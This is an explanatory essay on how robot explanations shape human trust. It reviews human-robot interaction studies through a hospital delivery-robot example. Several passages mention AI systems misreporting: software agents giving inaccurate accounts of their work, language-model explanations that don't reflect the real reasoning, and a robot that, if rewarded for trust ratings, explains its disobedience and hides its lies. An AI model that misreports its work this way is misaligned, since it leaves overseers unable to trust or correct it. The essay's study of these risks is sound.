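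The partner's explanation also wasn't much of a justification. The partner cited time pressure, and the students did have orders to be quick, but it didn't say why saving time was worth the risk of an explosion, for example because other soldiers depended on their report. Compared with the courier's three answers, this explanation falls between a causal explanation and a justification. A partner that gave such a reason might have done better.

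Whether an explanation makes a decision acceptable probably also depends on who bore the risk. The participants in the experiments on justifications only observed the robot's decision, whereas the students were walking behind the partner when the ground blew up. A hospital manager who reads in a log that the robot took blood to the surgical ward first can admire the reasoning because the decision didn't affect her, unlike the nurse who had to sit with the patient.

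Part of this difference comes from the questions. The students rated a statement that the partner would act in their best interest. A student who has just learned that the partner put speed ahead of her safety should agree with that less than before. An observer's own interests aren't at stake, so the same admission wouldn't count against the robot in the same way. Kox and colleagues also say they aim for trust that fits the partner's qualities, not for as much trust as possible. The choice explanation may have worked well by that standard, since the students learned something true and unwelcome about their partner's priorities.

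The experiments had similar results for competence. The students thought slightly better of the partner's ability once they knew that it had acted deliberately, and the observers considered the robot generally competent even when they disapproved of what it had done. Giving reasons for a choice seems to reassure people that the robot can think about it, but does less to reassure the person disadvantaged by the choice that the robot is on her side.

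The students liked the partner significantly less after the choice explanation, but they weren't significantly less willing to take it on another mission. Willingness to keep working with a partner may be a better measure of whether its decision was acceptable than how much people like the partner.

The students also reacted in much the same way to the human and the robot. Kox and colleagues had expected a difference, because earlier research suggested that people judge humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by results. But each group had only 22 students, so a direct comparison would usually have missed a difference smaller than about 0.85 standard deviations. Both partners were also characters on a screen, so an explosion could not physically hurt either of them.

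One experiment could show which of these accounts is right. Every participant would see the same courier put the blood first. Half would be on a team that loses points because of the delay, and the rest would only watch. Half of each group would then hear the causal explanation and half the justification. If the justification restores belief in the courier's benevolence only among the onlookers, people who lose out from a choice are hard to win over with reasons. If it works for both groups, the students' partner may have given a poor justification.

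### Suspicion without a complaint

An explanation may do little for a robot whose behaviour nobody objects to. In 2022 Ambsdorf and colleagues had two simulated robots play a competitive board game, one explaining its moves and the other only announcing them. People found the first more lively and human-like, but no more competent, intelligent, likeable or safe. A player's goal in such a game is already obvious, and a move that helps it win doesn't need a moral defence. The null result is therefore a poor guide to how the nurse would judge a good answer.

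People can also be suspicious of a robot that offers them something for nothing. Researchers call the hidden motives and dangers that people then imagine "phantom costs". People imagine them when someone they expect to be self-interested is too generous without explaining why. In research on offers between people, buyers avoided a very cheap flight because they suspected something was wrong with the aircraft. They became more willing to buy once they had an explanation for the price, such as uncomfortable seats.

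Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, asked 292 people to imagine a stranger offering them a cookie, sometimes with $2 for eating it. The stranger was either a person or a small humanoid robot, and said the cookies were left over from a meal with friends. People found this explanation fairly plausible from a person (5.5 on a seven-point scale) but not from a robot (2.8). The less plausible they found it, the more they suspected bad intentions, the less they trusted the stranger, and the less likely they were to take the cookie.

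Lebrun and colleagues measured plausibility but didn't vary it, so they couldn't establish that implausible explanations caused distrust. People who already distrusted the robot may have judged its explanation less plausible. The researchers expected an implausible explanation to harm moral trust more than trust in the robot's performance, but it was associated with lower trust of both kinds to a similar degree. If the link is causal, an implausible explanation could reduce trust in a robot's competence as well as its honesty.

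In *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs* (2026), the same researchers showed each of 664 people either a man or one of five robots, which ranged from machine-like to a near copy of him. The man or robot offered a parking space, in some cases with an unexplained $10. The $10 led people to see more of a mind behind the offer, and so to be more suspicious of it. People imagined more phantom costs when they found the man or robot lifelike or creepy, and fewer when they found him or it friendly or intelligent.

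These experiments suggest that a robot should give reasons that people can believe coming from a robot. Suppose the courier offers to bring the nurse's order ahead of three other wards'. If it says "I wanted to do you a favour", she may wonder what the pharmacy is covering up. "Your ward is on my way to the charging station" would probably reassure her more. Similarly, if painkillers arrive late, a courier that claims to have agonised over her patient's pain may be less convincing than one that says which rule it followed and what the rule protects.

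### Settling priorities before the next delivery

The nurse hears the robot's justification only after her patient has waited, so even if it is a good one, she might prefer a say in the decision. Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025), in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, studied how automation and explanation affect trust when a robot's requirements conflict. They recommend that robots balance automation with involving the user.

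Deciding when to involve the nurse is difficult. By her count, the courier lost 36 points by putting the blood first, nine more than the 27 it would have lost otherwise. Suppose that calling her would have delayed both deliveries by a minute, losing three points for the blood and four for the painkillers. Losing seven points to save nine is worthwhile only if she would overrule the courier more than 78% of the time. For most deliveries, the courier would do better to proceed without calling her.

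Agreeing on the ranking in advance, on the other hand, does the patients no harm. The nurse shouldn't set it alone, because a nurse on the surgical ward would have just as good a reason to put the blood first. The two wards could agree with the pharmacy on how many minutes of severe pain justify delaying a stable patient's blood by one minute, and the hospital could set the courier's penalties to match.

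The courier could then justify its decision better by saying that it took the blood first under the ranking both wards had agreed to, and by naming the person who can change that ranking. The nurse might still think the ranking is wrong, especially with a patient in pain beside her. But she would be objecting to a rule she helped make, and she could take her objection to that person.

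## When an explanation raises trust that the robot has not earned

A nurse who disputes a robot courier's decision may accept it once she has heard the reasons, even if the decision was bad. Experiments on explanation usually count a rise in trust as a success. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot that declined to help them immediately, and trust recovered better over time if the robot explained its refusal. That recovery is welcome if the robot was right to refuse, but would be a problem if it was wrong. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which reports a study of 286 people, notes that researchers have no standard way to compare methods of explanation and often rely on intuition.

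### A cooking partner that showed its intentions

Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, had 60 people play a cooking game with an artificial partner. Each person played 50 games, and in each one the two cooks shared a kitchen and had 50 seconds to complete as many recipes as they could. The partner ran the same simple planning program for everyone, but half the players could see its intentions on the screen, from its longer-term goal down to its next movement.

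Players who saw the intentions trusted the partner more (p = 0.028) and thought it contributed more to the team (p = 0.019). They pressed fewer keys (p = 0.046) but performed about as many useful actions, such as fetching an onion or serving a dish. Their team scores looked slightly lower, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.370).

Le Guillou and colleagues conclude that what a machine communicates about its behaviour may matter as much for trust as how well it performs. Their evidence is limited because every player had an equally skilled partner. In addition, none of their four questionnaire comparisons between groups had a p-value below 0.0125, the threshold under a strict correction for four tests. With 30 people in each group, the study would usually have missed a difference in scores smaller than about 0.5 standard deviations.

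The extra trust may have been partly earned. The partner was trying to make the same dishes as the player, so people who saw its intentions had good evidence that it shared their goal. But seeing the intentions raised their estimate of the partner's contribution more than it raised the contribution itself. Players who did more themselves also tended to score higher, which suggests that leaving work to this partner was often a mistake.

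### A scout with a faulty camera

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, varied the robot's ability as well as its explanations. Their 140 participants searched buildings in a simulated town after a robot scout declared each one safe or dangerous. They could put on protective gear, which took time, or go in without it and die if the building held a threat. One robot was always right. The other was right roughly four times in five, because its faulty camera missed gunmen and it sometimes called a dangerous building safe.

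Some robots gave only their verdict. Others added how confident they were, or what their chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected. A companion paper by the same researchers, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), adds a version that left out the microphone. (A POMDP is the planning method that Chen and colleagues' trust-building robot used.) The paper reports on 202 people, but its averages for the other versions match the first paper's almost exactly, so the two papers seem to share most of their participants.

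These are the results for the robot with the faulty camera:

| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Advice followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |

Someone who always obeyed this robot would have made the right choice about 80% of the time. People who heard no explanation did worse than that, while people whose explanations covered three sensors or the robot's confidence did better. Explanations made no significant difference with the robot that was always right.

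The useful explanations helped because they showed people when the robot might be wrong. If the camera detected nothing but the microphone picked up hostile voices, people had a reason to put on their gear. The robot's confidence also fell when its sensors disagreed. The two-sensor version left people unsure what to do when the camera detected no danger, and it didn't improve their trust or their decisions.

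Le Guillou's players could see what their partner would do next, but they couldn't tell when they would do better to ignore it. Wang and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment in which people who received an explanation before working with an automated system trusted it more, even though it was unreliable. They compare that explanation to an excuse. Such an explanation can raise trust in good and bad machines equally, because it doesn't help people tell them apart.

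However, even the useful explanations raised ratings of the faulty robot's ability almost to the level of the perfect robot, which scored 6.39 when it explained nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations made it more useful. That is reasonable if people were rating the robot and its warnings together, but a manager who saw only the ratings might send the robot out without a person to check it. People who heard only a confidence figure also felt they understood how the robot made decisions, although they couldn't learn from the figure that the camera needed repair.

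These explanations mainly concerned competence. The researchers' software can also make a robot give less weight to its partner's health, but neither experiment tested such a robot. To save time, it might call a building safe when it was only 70% sure. Its partner would not know that it had put saving time ahead of her health. If it reported the 70% instead, she could apply her own priorities and put on her gear.

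### Accepting the right decisions

A better measure of an explanation is whether it helps people accept sound decisions and reject unsound ones. Suppose a hospital collects 100 disputed decisions by its courier, and a panel that knows all the facts judges half of them sound. Some nurses see only what the courier did. Others also get a reassuring explanation, such as "patient safety always comes first". A third group gets a revealing one, which states what the courier knew, how sure it was and what it sacrificed. The results might be:

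| | Sound decisions accepted | Unsound decisions accepted | All decisions accepted | Nurses agree with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| **Reassuring** | 80% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| **Revealing** | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

The test subtracts the rise in acceptance of unsound decisions from the rise in acceptance of sound ones. The reassuring explanation scores 20 − 20 = 0, and the revealing one scores 20 − (−20) = 40. If we measured only overall acceptance, the reassuring explanation would seem the best and the revealing one would seem to have no effect.

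Reassurance looks better if the courier is usually right. If 90 decisions in 100 are sound, nurses agree with the panel 60% of the time with no explanation, 76% with the reassuring one and 80% with the revealing one. But suppose that accepting an unsound decision does ten times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. With no explanation, nurses wrongly reject 36 decisions and wrongly accept four, for a total harm of 36 + 40 = 76. Reassured nurses make fewer errors, but they wrongly accept six decisions, so the total rises to 18 + 60 = 78. With the revealing explanation, nurses wrongly accept only two, and the total is 18 + 20 = 38.

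The figures that Wang and colleagues report allow a rough version of this test on real people. Let *s* be the share of the faulty robot's right advice that people followed, and *u* the share of its wrong advice that they followed. Wang and colleagues say that the robot's errors made up 16.7% of cases, or one in six, so:

advice followed = (5/6)*s* + (1/6)*u*

correct decisions = (5/6)*s* + (1/6)(1 − *u*)

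Solving these for each version gives:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 78% | 57% |
| **Two sensors** | 81% | 59% |
| **Three sensors** | 91% | 34% |
| **Confidence** | 96% | 28% |

These estimates come from group averages and assume that everyone encountered errors at the same rate. Even so, the two-sensor explanation resembles the reassuring one in the invented example, and the last two explanations clearly helped people discriminate.

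*Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends measuring trust with both a questionnaire and a behaviour, such as how often people follow the robot. This is better than a questionnaire alone, but the total number of times people follow the robot can hide whether its advice was right or wrong when they did. Explanations did not significantly change how often people followed the faulty robot overall, because people followed more of its right advice and less of its wrong advice, and the two changes partly cancelled out.

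Researchers running the test should also separate decisions that were mistakes from decisions that reflected the wrong priorities. A confidence figure might help nurses spot when the courier has misread a door, but not when it gives too little weight to pain. Whether a choice between two patients is sound depends on whose values the panel uses, so the hospital needs to rank its priorities before the test.

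### When people credit the robot for their own choices

Ratings of a robot's goodwill can rise for reasons unrelated to its goals. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reanalysed the search missions and a later study in which the robot learned from its errors. The researchers had scripted the robot's readings, so people who worked with the same version of the robot received the same advice and differed only in what they did with that advice.

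Among 199 people from the first set of missions, those who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent and as having more integrity. Each additional ten percentage points of correct choices went with ratings about 0.3 points higher for benevolence and 0.2 points higher for integrity on a seven-point scale. Gurney and colleagues interpret this as a bias in which people attribute their results to the robot's character when their own choices made the difference. The link is only a correlation, and attentive people may both choose better and appreciate the robot more. But an explanation that helps the nurse make good decisions could also convince her that the courier means well, even if it contains no information about the courier's objective.

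People don't always learn most from the explanations they prefer. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, participants found explanations in words more usable, but they predicted a machine's behaviour better from a decision tree, which sets out the machine's choices as a series of branching conditions.

### Reasons that weren't the real ones

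Even an explanation that helps a nurse judge one of the courier's decisions may not give the reason the courier made it. If a model is too complex to read, software can produce an explanation afterwards. A widely used method called LIME takes one decision, such as refusing someone a loan, and fits a simple formula that gives the same answer as the model for that person, but not for every applicant. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) calls the result a rationalisation, because the formula for the next applicant would give different weights to income and debt.

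Suppose the courier's penalty for a late delivery is the square of the delay in minutes. Near a delay of two minutes, the penalty grows by about four points a minute. A simple formula fitted there would give a penalty of 4 + (8 × 4) = 36 points for a ten-minute delay, but the real penalty is 100. A nurse who relied on the formula would badly underestimate how much the courier would sacrifice to avoid a long delay.

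Mazzola and colleagues warned that when a robot explains itself through a language model, the explanation can be convincing without reflecting the system's reasoning. Software agents have also given inaccurate accounts of their work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in some tests.

Engineers can check a stated reason by changing it and running the decision again. If the courier says it took the blood first because the surgical patient might die, they can give it the same deliveries with records showing that the blood is only for restocking a fridge. If it still goes to the surgical ward first, the risk of death didn't decide the order. They can then swap the wards to see whether the destination did. If the courier changes its route when the risk disappears, the stated reason probably contributed, though other reasons may have too. The check assumes that the courier can't tell it is being tested.

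An honest explanation may lower trust, and sometimes it should. Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024), in *I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, gave 156 people online scenarios in which a teammate explained its actions. Explanations raised trust in an AI that had disobeyed orders but lowered trust in one that had lied. If designers reward a robot for high trust ratings, they may teach it to explain its disobedience and keep quiet about its lies. Under the acceptance test, the fall in trust would count as a success if the lie was unjustified.

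### Justified without being explained

Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a model without knowing its real reasons, or even how it works, if it is reliable and its decisions can be justified. Doctors and patients have trusted paracetamol for decades without a full account of how it relieves pain, because they trust the trials and regulators behind it. Understanding how a model works can also destroy trust in it. People would stop trusting a simple, transparent program for allocating donated organs if they learned that it marked down anyone who drove a red sports car.

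The main analogy is an appeal court. A judge reviewing a trial decision asks whether the stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover what motivated the trial judge. Someone low in a queue for a kidney should likewise get a moral case for the ranking, based on need, chances of survival and fair treatment, rather than a list of the model's weights.

This is a good standard for deciding whether a patient has been treated fairly, but trust in a robot's goals depends on what the robot will do next, which the standard can't establish. Babic and colleagues accept in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter to the appeal judge. A bribed judge might still have reached the right verdict and written good reasons for it, but nobody should let her hear another case.

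Suppose one courier robot ranks orders by the risk to patients, while another always serves the surgical ward first because its surgeons complain the most. If the surgical order is more urgent in 95 of 100 disputes, the second robot's choice can be justified by urgency in those 95. A reviewer who checks ten disputes at random has a 58% chance of seeing none of the five bad decisions. Checking all 100 would expose them, and Babic and colleagues recommend examining the overall pattern of outcomes. But if the surgical order had been more urgent every time, even a complete review would find nothing wrong, and the robot's priorities would cause harm only when another ward had an emergency.

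Babic and colleagues also want people, rather than software, to work out the justifications. When a robot justifies itself, people can confuse a claim about its decision with a claim about its objective, and this would avoid that. "Taking the blood first was right because the patient might have died" is a claim about the decision, which the hospital can defend without knowing how the courier reached it. "I took the blood first because the patient might have died" is also a claim about the courier's objective, and needs separate evidence. In the experiments on justification, the robots may have earned people's trust in the first claim, and people may then have extended that trust to the second.

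### Enough trust for the job

Webb and Hunt propose that teams aim for sufficient trust in a robot instead of as much trust as possible. They call this satisficing. The amount of trust required depends on the task. A slow rover mapping an empty building can work alone, but an unreliable drone flying near civilians needs closer human control. If trust is too low for a task, the team can build it up or give people more control, so that the task requires less of it. If trust is too high, a timely warning about the robot's limits can reduce it.

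They also imagine robots that estimate how much their teammates trust them, for example from how often people override them, and try to repair trust when it drops. But people may have lost trust for a good reason. In one experiment, the researchers cut off communication between people and their robots, and a participant said afterwards, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." A robot that restored trust before anyone had fixed the radio would put the participant in danger.

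The trust a task requires can also exceed the trust a robot deserves. Suppose a night delivery is acceptable only if the nurse can be 95% sure that the courier will make trade-offs she would accept, but the evidence supports only 80%. An explanation that raises her confidence from 70% to 80% is useful, but one that raises it to 95% would meet the requirement while exposing her patients to a risk she doesn't know about. The hospital should send a porter with the courier, or use it only for daytime deliveries for which 80% is enough.
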